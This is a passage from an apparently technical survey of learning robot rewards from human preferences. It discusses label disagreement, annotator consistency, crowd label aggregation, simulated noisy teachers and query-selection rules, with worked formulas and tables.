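Researchers can't assume an answer is correct, even when the person giving it is alert. To check it, they have to compare it with something else, usually a benchmark's reward formula, another person's answer, or the same person's answer on another occasion. A mismatch, called label disagreement, doesn't show which of the two is wrong, and sometimes neither is.

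### Why labels disagree

Suppose a robot crosses a living room twice, once straight past the sofa and once in a wide curve around it. Someone who prefers the curve may press the wrong key by accident, which makes the label wrong.

If two routes differ by only a few centimetres, the person can't tell them apart and has to guess. About half of these guesses will contradict a reward formula, which nearly always gives the two routes different scores. Guessing between two equally good routes is hardly a mistake, but it does waste a query.

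A person can also miss a detail. For example, the robot may scrape a table leg on the side facing away from the camera, and a viewer may choose that clip because they can't see the scrape. Their label accurately reflects what they saw, but it trains the robot to do something they don't want.

Some labels don't depend on what the robot did. A person may tend to press the left key or to choose whichever clip came last, especially when the choice is hard or dull.

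Two users can also give contradictory labels without either being wrong, because they want different things. A parent with a toddler on the floor may want the robot to take a wide curve, while a neighbour in a hurry wants it to go in a straight line. If an engineer treats one person's labels as noise, the robot will suit only the other household.

### Comparing people with reward formulas

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated drone to fly repeated vertical loops. One person compared pairs of 1.25-second clips, labelling 1,000 pairs and answering "can't tell" for another 64. The same person had already written a reward formula for the manoeuvre, so the researchers could compare the labels with the formula.

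| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person chose a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula scored clip 1 higher | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula scored clip 2 higher | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the person and the formula agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. Random answers would have agreed with the formula about half the time.

This annotator knew the formula as well as anyone, so inexperience can't explain the result. Merk and colleagues attribute it to the formula, which rewards speed along a target circle and penalizes drifting out of the circle's plane and abrupt changes in the control commands. They argue that a viewer judges the whole manoeuvre by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to capture in a formula that scores one moment at a time.

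That is probably part of the explanation, but the figures don't rule out others. The researchers note that a viewer sees the shape of the loop but not the control commands, and that how the loop looks depends on the camera angle. So the formula may have counted faults that the annotator would have cared about but couldn't see. The program also chose a third or a half of the pairs (the paper gives both figures) because copies of the reward model disagreed about them, and such pairs are often hard to tell apart. Nobody repeated any pairs, so the number of slips is unknown.

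The annotator may also have had a habit of choosing the first clip. In the table, the annotator chose clip 1 in 56% of the pairs without ties, while the formula scored it higher in 53%. The paper doesn't report whether the clips appeared in random order, so the first clip may really have been better slightly more often. If the whole excess over 50% came from habit, the annotator would have chosen clip 1 automatically in about 12% of these pairs. Half of those choices would have been right by luck, so the habit would have made about 6% of labels wrong, far fewer than the 39% that contradict the formula.

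The study's only annotator was an expert, so it provides little evidence about how reliable non-experts are. It does give reason to question the usual measure of reliability, which is agreement with the formula. The expert agreed with it only 60.7% of the time, and researchers might well have called a volunteer with the same score unreliable.

Agreement was even lower in the pen task of the Adroit benchmark, where a simulated five-fingered robot hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined human labels from an earlier project for two sets of recordings and found that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the benchmark's reward.

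Yang and colleagues call these labels exceptionally noisy, but random noise doesn't explain why 60% of them contradicted the reward. Someone pressing keys at random would contradict it about half the time, and with more than a hundred labels, chance would rarely raise that to 60%. People may have judged the clips by a different standard, or the clips may not have shown what the reward formula measures. The cause may also be technical, such as counting ties as contradictions.

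The robot's performance doesn't settle whether most of the labels were wrong. Policies trained on them with the researchers' own method scored 70 and 89 points on the two datasets, which seems far too high for mostly wrong labels, but training on fixed recordings keeps a robot close to the recorded behaviour, so good recordings can produce a good policy even with a bad reward. Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on other tasks to avoid this problem. A better test would be to show the contradicted pairs to several new people. If they chose the same clips as the original labellers, the error would more likely be in the benchmark reward than in the labels.

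In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers could see each clip's total reward, but when teaching a simulated arm to open a window, they sometimes knowingly chose the clip with the lower total. The paper shows one such pair and reports that most labellers chose the lower-scoring clip in comparisons of this kind. It suggests that a clip can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

The window formula makes this plausible because it has no term for neat movement. It combines how close the handle is to its target with how close the robot's hand is to the handle. Since the volunteers could see the totals, they probably wanted something the formula leaves out, rather than overlooking progress it had counted. But the paper doesn't report how often they made these choices, and they were asked to avoid ties, which must have led to some guesses when the options were close.

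### Asking the same person again

Researchers can check reliability without a formula by comparing each person's answers with their own answers to the same question. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people about the same 25 pairs of robot routes three times, collecting 2,325 answers. In each route, a simulated robot moved around boxes and past a standing person. Participants saw each pair through a virtual-reality headset, in a video from the standing person's viewpoint, and in a video from above, in an order that varied between participants. They watched the two routes one after the other, couldn't replay them, and had to pick one.

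On average, the participants were about 25 years old and rated their experience with robots at 3.6 out of 7. They were more like ordinary users than the drone's annotator was, though some probably knew a lot about robots.

People gave the same answer in the headset and the overhead video for 69.2% of pairs, in the headset and the first-person video for 68.6%, and in the two videos for 67.0%. About three in ten answers therefore changed with the display. Some people were much more consistent than others, with standard deviations of 10 to 14 percentage points.

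De Heuvel and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on the interface and advise researchers to use one interface throughout. The advice is sensible, but the study's percentages don't establish that the interface caused the changes in people's answers. No one judged the same pair twice in the same interface, so many of those changes could be ordinary inconsistency. In the FARPLS experiment with a robot arm, people using a plain screen gave the same answer to only 79% of repeated pairs, even though the display stayed the same.

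The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect. When people's answers differed between the headset and a video, they tended to choose shorter, straighter routes in the video, and sometimes routes that took the robot closer to the person. Random guesses wouldn't favour any particular kind of route. But the researchers did not run significance tests on these changes because they hadn't controlled how the two routes in each pair differed.

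A separate policy was also trained on the labels from each interface. The robot trained on headset labels kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on overhead labels and 1.25 metres for one trained without preferences. With only one policy per interface, part of the gap could come from chance in training.

It isn't obvious which labels a robot should learn from. The headset gives a better sense of a machine driving toward you, but the overhead view shows detours more clearly. Participants felt more confident in the headset, yet their headset answers did not match their other answers meaningfully more often than the two sets of video answers matched each other. The differences give some reason to recheck the Pittsburgh study's assumption that a screen can replace a physical robot, at least for robots that move around people,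 though the headset study did not include a physical robot either.

The same data could also help compare novices with experienced users. De Heuvel and colleagues recorded experience with robots but did not report whether experienced participants were more consistent. Each participant in this study had a different set of pairs, so a stronger test would give both groups the same pairs.

### Combining labels from a hundred people

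Crowdsourcing divides the work among many people, who may not all want the same thing. If half the annotators prefer a Hopper that stays steady and half prefer one that rushes forward, a single reward model has to be a compromise between the two.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, replace the single reward model with a mixture of four, which they call experts. The system first encodes the robot's states and actions in the clip. A small network called the router then gives each expert a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. At step $t$ of clip $\sigma$, the reward is

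$$\hat{r}_t(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat{r}_t^{\,k}(\sigma)$$

where $g_k(\sigma)$ is the weight of expert $k$ and $\hat{r}_t^{\,k}(\sigma)$ is that expert's reward. If two experts had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and gave rewards of 2 and 5, the result would be 2.9. The rewards then go into the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Training also penalizes the system for relying on some experts much more than others. Without this penalty, a single expert took over.

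The labels for simulated walking, running and maze tasks came from 100 crowd annotators. PrefMoE averaged 84.3 over six walking and running tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same system with only one expert module. On five robot-arm tasks labeled by ten annotators, PrefMoE averaged 74.6% and the single-module version 73.4%. PrefMoE came first on only three of those five tasks, and a much simpler reward model did best at closing a window.

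To test whether variety among annotators causes the problem, Yuan and colleagues varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of pairs the same. PrefMoE's score hardly changed, but the single-expert system, which did about as well as PrefMoE with 10 annotators, fell clearly behind with 100. This could be because a larger crowd has more conflicting standards, or because it included more careless people. The paper illustrates how annotators can disagree with each other and how one annotator can change their mind, but doesn't report how often either happened.

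PrefMoE's design also limits how well it can handle differences in taste. Its router receives the clip but not the identity of the person who labelled it. The system can therefore learn to judge different kinds of movement differently, but it makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about the same pair of clips. That may help a company that wants one robot to suit most customers, but it doesn't let a robot adapt to an individual customer's taste.

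### The cost of random mistakes

Random mistakes make a preference look weaker in the labels but don't reverse it. Suppose that, without mistakes, people would choose steady movement over fast movement 60% of the time, a lead of 20 percentage points. If 10% of the answers flip at random, they choose steady movement 58% of the time (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%), and the lead shrinks to 16 points.

In general, if a share $e$ of the answers flips, a lead of $m$ becomes

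$$(1-e)\,m - e\,m = (1-2e)\,m$$

The random error in the measured lead is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ answers. To see the smaller lead as clearly as before, the error has to shrink by the same factor of $1-2e$. The number of answers must therefore grow by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

The table applies this to a task that needs 700 answers without mistakes, at 4 seconds per answer.

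| Flipped answers | Increase | Answers needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 700 | 47 minutes |
| 10% | 1.6 times | about 1,100 | 73 minutes |
| 20% | 2.8 times | about 1,900 | 2.2 hours |
| 30% | 6.3 times | about 4,400 | 4.9 hours |
| 40% | 25 times | 17,500 | 19 hours |

If 50% of the answers are flipped, they contain no information, and no number of them is enough. The formula works best when the choices are fairly evenly divided. For lopsided choices, flips raise the number of answers needed by more than the table suggests, because a few clean answers would have been enough. Robot training can also fail in ways the formula leaves out. In a simulated button-pressing test in *Residual Reward Models*, flipping 10% of the labels left an existing method with a success rate of 16%, while a robot trained on the true reward always succeeded.

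Researchers seldom know $e$, but they can estimate it by repeating queries. If mistakes are random and independent, two answers to the same pair match when both are right or both are flipped. The chance of a match is

$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

and rearranging this gives $(1-2e)^2 = 2A-1$. The increase in the number of answers is therefore $1/(2A-1)$, which researchers can calculate directly from the share of matching answers. For the 79% consistency of the plain FARPLS interface, it is 1.7 times, and for the 89% of the full interface, 1.3 times.

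If every changed answer in the virtual-reality study were a random mistake, a match rate of 69% would mean that 19% of answers were flipped, and people would need to answer about 2.6 times as many queries. The actual share of random mistakes should be lower, since the display probably caused some of the changes.

### Why more labels don't fix consistent mistakes

More labels help only if users' mistakes cancel out. If most answers share the same mistake, more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong conclusion. Suppose 60% of answers favour the clip that users would reject if they saw everything in it. The majority of 11 independent answers is then wrong 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

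People often make this kind of mistake because they miss details. Some users of the plain FARPLS interface, for example, overlooked how hard the robot pressed on things. If the robot works faster when it presses hard, users who notice the speed but not the force will consistently favour rough handling. A force reading on the screen or a better camera angle would help, as the added lines helped people judge OpenAI's grasping robot.

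Habits are easier to deal with, because randomizing which side each clip appears on turns them into random mistakes. If someone automatically presses the left key for 20% of queries, only 10% of their answers will be the opposite of what they prefer. Training then requires 1.6 times as many answers, but the mistakes don't teach the robot anything false.

When people's preferences differ, someone has to decide whom the robot should serve. Labels from more people give a better estimate of the average preference, but if a user differs from the average, only that user's own answers can bring the robot closer to what that user wants.

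### Catching unreliable answers

An attention check is a query with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a robot that walks and one that lies on its back. Five checks catch most people who aren't watching, since someone guessing has a 3% chance of getting all five right. But a careful person who gets 5% of answers wrong by mistake has a 23% chance of failing at least one. If one mistake is allowed, 2% of these careful people fail, but 19% of guessers pass. The correct answer should be on the left in some checks and on the right in others, or a person who always presses the same key could pass.

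Attention checks do not test whether users notice subtle details, because the pairs have to be easy. With harder pairs, somebody has to decide which answer is right. If Merk and colleagues had used their reward formula to decide this for ordinary pairs, the person who wrote the formula would have failed about four in ten. A strict check of this kind could remove people whose preferences the formula fails to capture and keep those who agree with it.

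Repeated queries need no right answer, which makes them better suited to matters of taste. Swapping the sides on the second showing also reveals users who habitually pick the same side, who would otherwise look perfectly consistent. But a few repeats give only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. Someone whose answers would match 80% of the time in the long run will usually match on 6 to 10 out of 10 repeats. Ten repeats each are enough to compare two large groups, as FARPLS did, but not to decide whether to discard an individual's labels. Repeated queries also can't detect an error that a person makes both times, for example by overlooking the same detail.

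When the number of answers is limited, asking about more pairs is usually better than asking about each pair several times and taking the majority answer. If 20% of answers are flipped at random, the majority of three is still wrong 10% of the time. By the formula above, taking the majority reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 1.7, but each pair takes three answers, so the reward model would learn more from three different pairs. Repeats are therefore more useful for measuring consistency than for correcting labels.

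When several people label, a program can give some of them more influence. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value $\alpha_k$ for each person $k$ together with the reward model. The chance that this person prefers clip A becomes

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R_A - R_B)}}$$

With a reward gap of 1, a trust value of 1 gives the usual 73% chance that the person picks the better clip. A value of 0 gives 50%, so the person's answers have no influence. A value of −1 gives 27%, so the program treats each answer as evidence for the opposite choice. A negative value could therefore make the labels usable even if someone misread the instructions and picked the worse clip every time. The method also doesn't require people to label the same pairs.

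However, the labels alone can't show which users' answers are reversed, because flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start by weighting everyone equally, so the larger group sets the direction, and they assume that this group is the reliable one. In synthetic tests that met this assumption, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time.

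With real people, the larger group may simply have different tastes from the smaller one. If most annotators want a fast robot and one wants a slow one, the method may give that person a negative trust value and count their answers as votes for speed. This would be the wrong correction for a robot in that person's home. With one annotator, there is no larger group to compare with, and the trust value only rescales the reward.

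Other programs filter individual answers instead of people, removing labels to which the reward model assigns a very low probability. Yuan and colleagues tested one such method, RIME, adapted to fixed recordings. It raised the average score of a simple reward model from 60.7 to 67.3 on the walking and running tasks, but did worse than the unfiltered model on three of the five robot-arm tasks. They suspect that the filter removed ambiguous cases along with the errors. With a single user and a small budget, a surprising answer may also be the first sign of a preference that the model hasn't learned yet, so showing that pair again would be safer than deleting the label.

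## How well do simulated teachers stand in for people?

Researchers use simulated teachers to test most methods for training robots from preferences. The most common kind always picks the clip with the higher total reward. People are less consistent, so some researchers now program simulated teachers to make errors.

### Why researchers use them

Robot training depends partly on chance, so a fair comparison takes many runs. Comparing two methods on four tasks with ten runs each takes 80 runs. At 1,000 queries per run and 4 seconds per query, the labelling would take about 89 hours. The answers from one run are of little use in the next, because each robot learns differently and produces its own clips. Any later change to a method would mean collecting new answers.

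A simulated teacher answers all of these queries at almost no cost. It labels every method's queries the same way, so no method does better because its labeller was more careful. Researchers also know the reward function behind the answers, so they can score the trained robot exactly. They can also add one kind of error to the answers while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible with people.

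Kaufmann and colleagues want more research with real people, but they still think synthetic feedback should be a core part of testing because it makes comparisons cheap, fair and systematic. They object to relying on it alone. A simulated teacher needs a known reward function, and people's answers are most useful for tasks that don't have one.

### Five kinds of error

In *B-Pref* (2021), Lee, Smith and colleagues introduced a benchmark with an error-free teacher and five others, each of which departs from it in one way. The chance that a teacher prefers clip A is

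$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta G_A}}{e^{\beta G_A} + e^{\beta G_B}}, \qquad G_A = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r^A_t$$

Here $r^A_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of clip A, and $H$ is the number of steps. A higher $\beta$ makes the teacher pick the better clip more reliably, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes early steps count less. The error-free teacher has $\gamma = 1$ and an infinitely large $\beta$.

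The noisy teacher has $\beta = 1$, so its errors follow exactly the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. It errs 27% of the time when the total rewards are 2 and 1, but almost never when they are 12 and 1.

The short-sighted teacher has $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose clip A earns a reward of 1 on the first of ten steps and nothing afterwards, while clip B earns 0.5 on the last step only. A has the higher total, but its early reward counts for only $0.9^9$, or 0.39, so the teacher picks B.

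Another teacher flips a random 10% of its answers, even when the right one is obvious. When it compares a robot that walks with one lying on its back, it picks the one on its back one time in ten.

The skipping teacher gives no answer when both clips are poor, meaning that the higher of the two totals is below a threshold:

$$\max(R_A, R_B) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$$

With a threshold of 5, it skips a pair with totals of 3 and 4 but answers if the totals are 3 and 6.

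The last teacher declares a tie when the totals are close:

$$|R_A - R_B| < \delta_{\text{equal}}$$

With a threshold of 1, totals of 10 and 10.6 produce a tie.

Lee and colleagues used these teachers to compare PEBBLE with an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE did better on most tasks, with large leads on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the error-free teacher and the ones that skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly with the noisy teacher and the one that made random mistakes. A good result with the error-free teacher is therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles wrong answers.

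For the four-legged robot, training worked better when the simulated teacher could skip a pair of clips or call a tie than when it always chose the clip with the higher reward. This is a reason to offer people the same options, although they have to judge by eye whether two clips are equally good, whereas a program can calculate this.

Researchers can also use the benchmark for studies that would take too long with people. With the error-free teacher, it made little difference on most tasks whether the robot asked more questions early, more questions late or the same number throughout. The timing might matter with a person, who could answer more of the questions before getting tired if the robot asked more of them early.

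Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these errors may not individually match real human behaviour. The 10% error rate and the 0.9 weighting are test settings, not estimates of how people answer.

### The same training with a crowd

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, directly compared the error-free teacher with people. They trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, to stand, walk and run. Fifty crowd workers judged each pair of clips, and the majority's choice became the label. Each task had ten rounds of 200 pairs, and training used 100 pairs from each round. The crowd therefore gave 100,000 answers per task to supply 1,000 labels.

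The table shows the robots' scores as a share of the score of a robot trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, up to the last round | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Simulated teacher, up to the last round | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Crowd, after the last round | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Simulated teacher, after the last round | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

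Labels from the crowd and the simulated teacher worked about equally well while they were being collected, although the crowd's did better at the very start. After a single round of labels on the same clips, the crowd led by 0.66 to 0.54 on standing and by 0.87 to 0.69 on walking. When labelling ended, the robots kept practising with the final reward model, and those trained by the simulated teacher did better.

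Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people are good at judging clumsy, random movement but struggle once every clip looks nearly right. The walking results fit this explanation, because the crowd and the simulated teacher agreed less in the last two rounds. But on standing, where the final gap was largest, agreement rose slightly toward the end. The scoring may explain part of the gap. It uses the same reward as the simulated teacher, so if people have a different idea of good standing, the robot trained on their feedback loses points.

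The researchers conclude that simulated teachers are good enough for developing methods. Their results support this only in part, because they trained just one method, so they couldn't check whether people and simulated teachers would rank several methods in the same order. Taking the majority of 50 labels also removes most of the random mistakes that a single user's labels would contain.

### Errors that depend on the clips

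People are more likely to confuse two similar walks than a walk and a fall. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, study such errors, whose probability depends on what is in the clips. If $N(A,B)$ is the chance that the teacher flips its answer to a pair, then

$$P(A \succ B) = P^*(A \succ B)\,[1 - N(A,B)] + P^*(B \succ A)\,N(A,B)$$

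where $P^*$ describes the answers without flips. With uniform noise, such as B-Pref's random mistakes, $N$ is the same for every pair. With feature-dependent noise it varies. For example, it can depend on the distance $d$ between the two recorded movements:

$$N(A,B) = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{d^2}\right)$$

If $d^2$ is 10, the teacher flips 10% of its answers, and if $d^2$ is 2, it flips half. Other versions of the teacher flip answers when the robot uses much more force in one clip than in the other, which can make its movement look unstable, or when the reward model predicts nearly the same total reward for both clips.

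Li and colleagues tested RIME, the label filter from the last section, against these errors. RIME can also reverse labels, and its developers designed it for uniform noise. The table shows the final scores of three simulated robots, averaged over five runs each, when 30% of the labels were wrong.

| Which labels are wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
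| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Large difference in force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Close predictions by the reward model | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements and close predictions | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Scores on HalfCheetah and Quadruped were lower with every kind of feature-dependent error in the table than with random errors, but scores on Walker were higher. The scores varied a lot between runs, often with a standard deviation above 100 points, so only the largest gaps are convincing, such as HalfCheetah's drop from 473 to 182. In that case, the reward model has no clear prediction for the wrong labels to contradict, so they are hard for RIME to detect.

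Filtering didn't reliably beat using the labels unfiltered. Li and colleagues compared RIME, which filters labels, with three methods that don't, including PEBBLE, across eight kinds of error and four error rates. RIME came first in 6% of the tests on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. One of the four methods chosen at random would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than chance on Walker and Quadruped but not on HalfCheetah.

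Some of these errors are probably harsher than those a confused person would make. When the program targets close predictions, it flips every label in the chosen group. A person who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right about half the time. No people labelled anything in these experiments, and Li and colleagues leave the question of how often non-experts make such errors to future studies.

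They did try a vision-language model, an AI system that can interpret images, as the teacher for CartPole, a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The smallest model's answers were wrong 46% of the time, yet the trained program scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Scores closer to zero are better, and almost error-free labels gave about −23. By the formula in the last section, random errors at the 46% rate would multiply the number of answers needed by about 140. Most of the model's mistakes, however, involved nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm. Researchers can therefore tell little about the damage to training from an error rate unless they also know which pairs the errors affect.

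### Judging one clip at a time

In some robot training, people label a single clip good or bad. In their July 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues adapt the B-Pref errors to this kind of label. Each simulated user scores a clip between 0 and 1 by taking a weighted average of three qualities, such as stability, energy efficiency and a regular gait, and calls the clip good if the score $s$ is above 0.5.

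Suppose a clip scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 on the three qualities, and the user's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The overall score is 0.58, so its label is "good". The table shows how each error changes this label at the lower of the paper's two noise levels.

| Error | Rule for one clip | Label for a score of 0.58 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | The chance of "good" is $1/(1+e^{-(s-0.5)})$ | "Good" 52% of the time |
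| Short-sightedness | Later steps count more toward the score | Depends on how the clip ends |
| Random mistake | Flip 10% of labels | "Bad" 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discard 10% of labels at random | No label 10% of the time |
| Tie | Label 0.5 if $s$ is within 0.1 of the threshold | 0.5 |

For each label, the program picks one of the five errors at random and applies its rule. This changes 16% of the labels at the lower noise level and 28% at the higher one. Kim and colleagues used 30 simulated users to test a method that groups people with similar tastes. The method largely kept its lead over other methods at both noise levels.

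The noisy choice rule is much noisier here than in B-Pref. Scores can't exceed 1, so even a perfect clip is labeled "good" only 62% of the time. A fifth of all labels follow this rule, so it alone makes 8% to 10% of all labels wrong, which is more than half of the wrong labels at the lower level.

The skips are also unrealistic, because a person would skip clips that are hard to judge, while the program discards labels at random. Every simulated user makes the same mixture of errors, so none is more careless than the others. The large differences in consistency in the virtual-reality study suggest that real people do vary in carelessness. Kim and colleagues plan to test their method with real people.

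### What these teachers leave out

None of these teachers gets tired. A programmer could make the error rate rise during the session, but would have to guess how fast.

Simulated teachers apply the same reward function throughout a session, while a person's standards can change. One man in the FARPLS study, for example, stopped worrying about collisions.

The simulated teachers above also have no beliefs about what the robot can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. For example, someone who thinks a robot can't recover from a stumble may prefer a slow, cautious walk to a fast, wobbly one.

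Contrast effects, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe, can also make a clip look better or worse because of what came before it. After watching several falls, a person might call a mediocre hop good. Kim and colleagues' simulated users keep the threshold at 0.5 whatever they have just judged.

A simulated teacher answers immediately, but people take seconds to minutes. Training has to allow for these delays, which already caused problems with Hopper in 2017.

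People can misunderstand the task. If someone thinks a robot should move its legs quickly, when the goal is to cover more ground, most of their labels may share the same error. Researchers try to prevent this with written guides, in-person sessions or a chat where labellers can ask questions. A simulated teacher computes its labels from the reward function, so it can't make this mistake. It also uses exact data from the simulator, including details that a person can't see in a video.

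### Who gave the feedback?

Even when a paper reports human feedback, it may have come from the authors. The table lists the main studies with people so far.

| Study | Who answered | Robot | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, six benchmark tasks | Hired contractors who didn't know the robots | Simulated | 700 per task |
| Christiano and colleagues, two benchmark tasks and the backflip | The authors | Simulated | 700 to 900 per task |
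| PEBBLE | The authors | Simulated | 50 to 200 per behaviour |
| Hejna and Sadigh, four tasks | One expert in the method | Simulated | 36 to 100 per policy |
| Hejna and Sadigh, extra test on one task | Three more people familiar with robot learning | Simulated | 48 per policy |
| *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* | 20 non-expert users | Simulated | 8.7 per minute |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Crowd workers, 50 per pair | Simulated | 1,000 labelled pairs per task |
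| Lyu and colleagues | 12 people, most of whom knew little about robots, then 42 others | Simulated | 36, then 115 per person |
| Merk and colleagues | One expert, who had also written the reward formula | Simulated | 1,064 |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | 31 people with mixed experience | Simulated | 75 per person |
| *CLARIFY* | The authors | Simulated | 20 or 100 per run |
| Shankar and colleagues | Ten recruited adults with paralysis | On video | 41 per person |
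| Torne and colleagues, toast task | Annotators | Physical, on video | 295 |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | One main labeller | Simulated | Up to 500 per method |

In six of the 14 rows, the answers came from the authors or from people who already knew the method, the task or robot learning. These six rows include the best-known examples of training with few queries, such as PEBBLE's backflip, which used 50 queries.

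The studies with outsiders mostly answer different questions. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a robot, and the participants with paralysis didn't finish their comparisons. Metcalf and colleagues did train robots on outsiders' answers, but each label combined the votes of 50 people.

An author's success in teaching a behaviour with 50 answers shows that 50 answers can contain enough information. A non-expert's 50 answers may contain less, because the author knows what the robot can do, which differences matter to the reward model and when to skip a pair. An author's failure is more informative, because if an expert can't teach a task with a given number of answers, a non-expert probably can't either.

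The table contains even less evidence about physical robots. Hejna and Sadigh tested policies on a real arm, but their experiments with human feedback covered only four simulated tasks. Torne and colleagues' annotators judged a real arm, but on video.

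## Which questions should the robot ask?

A robot with 1,000 recorded clips has 499,500 possible pairs. A person who answers 100 queries sees about 0.02% of them, so it matters which pairs the program picks. A good query should give the reward model new information and be one the person can answer. These aims often conflict, because the pairs a reward model is least sure about can look identical to a person.

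### Four selection rules

Random choice gives every pair the same chance. With $n$ clips, that chance is

$$P(\text{pair}) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}$$

This rule needs no reward model and shows the person a fair sample of what the robot does. But it uses some queries on pairs whose answers the reward model can already predict, such as a walking robot and one lying on its back.

Ensemble disagreement uses several reward models trained on the same labels. Each model $k$ predicts the chance that the person prefers clip A, and the program picks the pairs for which the predictions are most spread out:

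$$D(A,B) = \operatorname{std}_k\, P_k(A \succ B)$$

The standard deviation is 33 percentage points if three models predict 90%, 50% and 10%, and zero if all three predict 50%. Christiano and colleagues used three models, each fitted to a different random sample of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the 10% on which the models disagreed most.

Volume removal and information gain instead use a probability distribution over many possible reward functions. In the experiments below that use these rules, the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as speed and distance from an obstacle, so each possible reward function is a list of weights, $w$.

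Volume removal looks for the query $Q$ whose answer $q$ should rule out as many of these possibilities as it can. It maximizes

$$V(Q) = \mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_w\,[\,1 - P(q \mid Q, w)\,]$$

A list of weights becomes less plausible if it gave the person's actual answer a low probability. For two clips, the formula simplifies to $V = 1 - \bar{p}^{\,2} - (1-\bar{p})^2$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average predicted chance that the person prefers clip A. $V$ is highest when $\bar{p}$ is 50%.

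Information gain measures how much the answer should reduce the uncertainty about $w$. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss:

$$I(Q) = H(\bar{p}) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(p_w)], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p_w$ is the chance that a person with weights $w$ prefers A. The term $H(\bar{p})$ measures how unsure the robot is about the answer. The other term measures how unsure the person would be, and subtracting it lowers the score of questions that are hard to answer.

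### An example with two possible rewards

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup to someone who cares about either speed or smoothness, and the robot considers the two equally likely. Clip A is slightly faster and clip B slightly smoother. Someone who wants speed would pick A 55% of the time, and someone who wants smoothness would pick A 45% of the time. The average chance of picking A is 50%, so $H(\bar{p})$ is 1 bit. But even if the robot knew which the person wanted, their choice would still be almost as uncertain, with $H(0.55) = 0.993$ bits. The answer therefore gives the robot only 0.007 bits of information about what the person wants.

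If the clips differ clearly, the two chances might be 90% and 10%. The average is still 50%, but the person's own uncertainty is only 0.469 bits, so the answer yields 0.53 bits, more than 70 times as much as with the similar clips. If the person picks A, the robot's belief that they want speed rises from 50% to 90%, compared with 55% for the similar clips.

The table compares the rules on these pairs and two others.

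| Pair | Chance of A if the person wants speed | Chance of A if they want smoothness | Disagreement | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Slight difference | 55% | 45% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.007 bits |
| Clear difference | 90% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| A is better either way | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.18 | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the first three pairs the same top score, although the identical clips can't teach the robot anything. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove that a query with identical options always maximizes the volume removal formula. They also give an example of a nearly useless question that the method would choose. If a robot knows only that its user wants it to reach for a plate at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second, volume removal would have it ask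 the user to compare 4.9 with 5.1. The answer would halve the range, but no one could see the difference between those two speeds.

The rule still worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search, which often stops at a reasonably good query before it finds the top-scoring one, a useless comparison of two identical clips. Information gain gives identical clips the lowest possible score and takes about as long to compute.

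The last row of the table shows that an easy question isn't always useful. Both kinds of user would almost certainly pick A, so their answer wouldn't help the robot tell them apart.

### Why the pairs in dispute look identical

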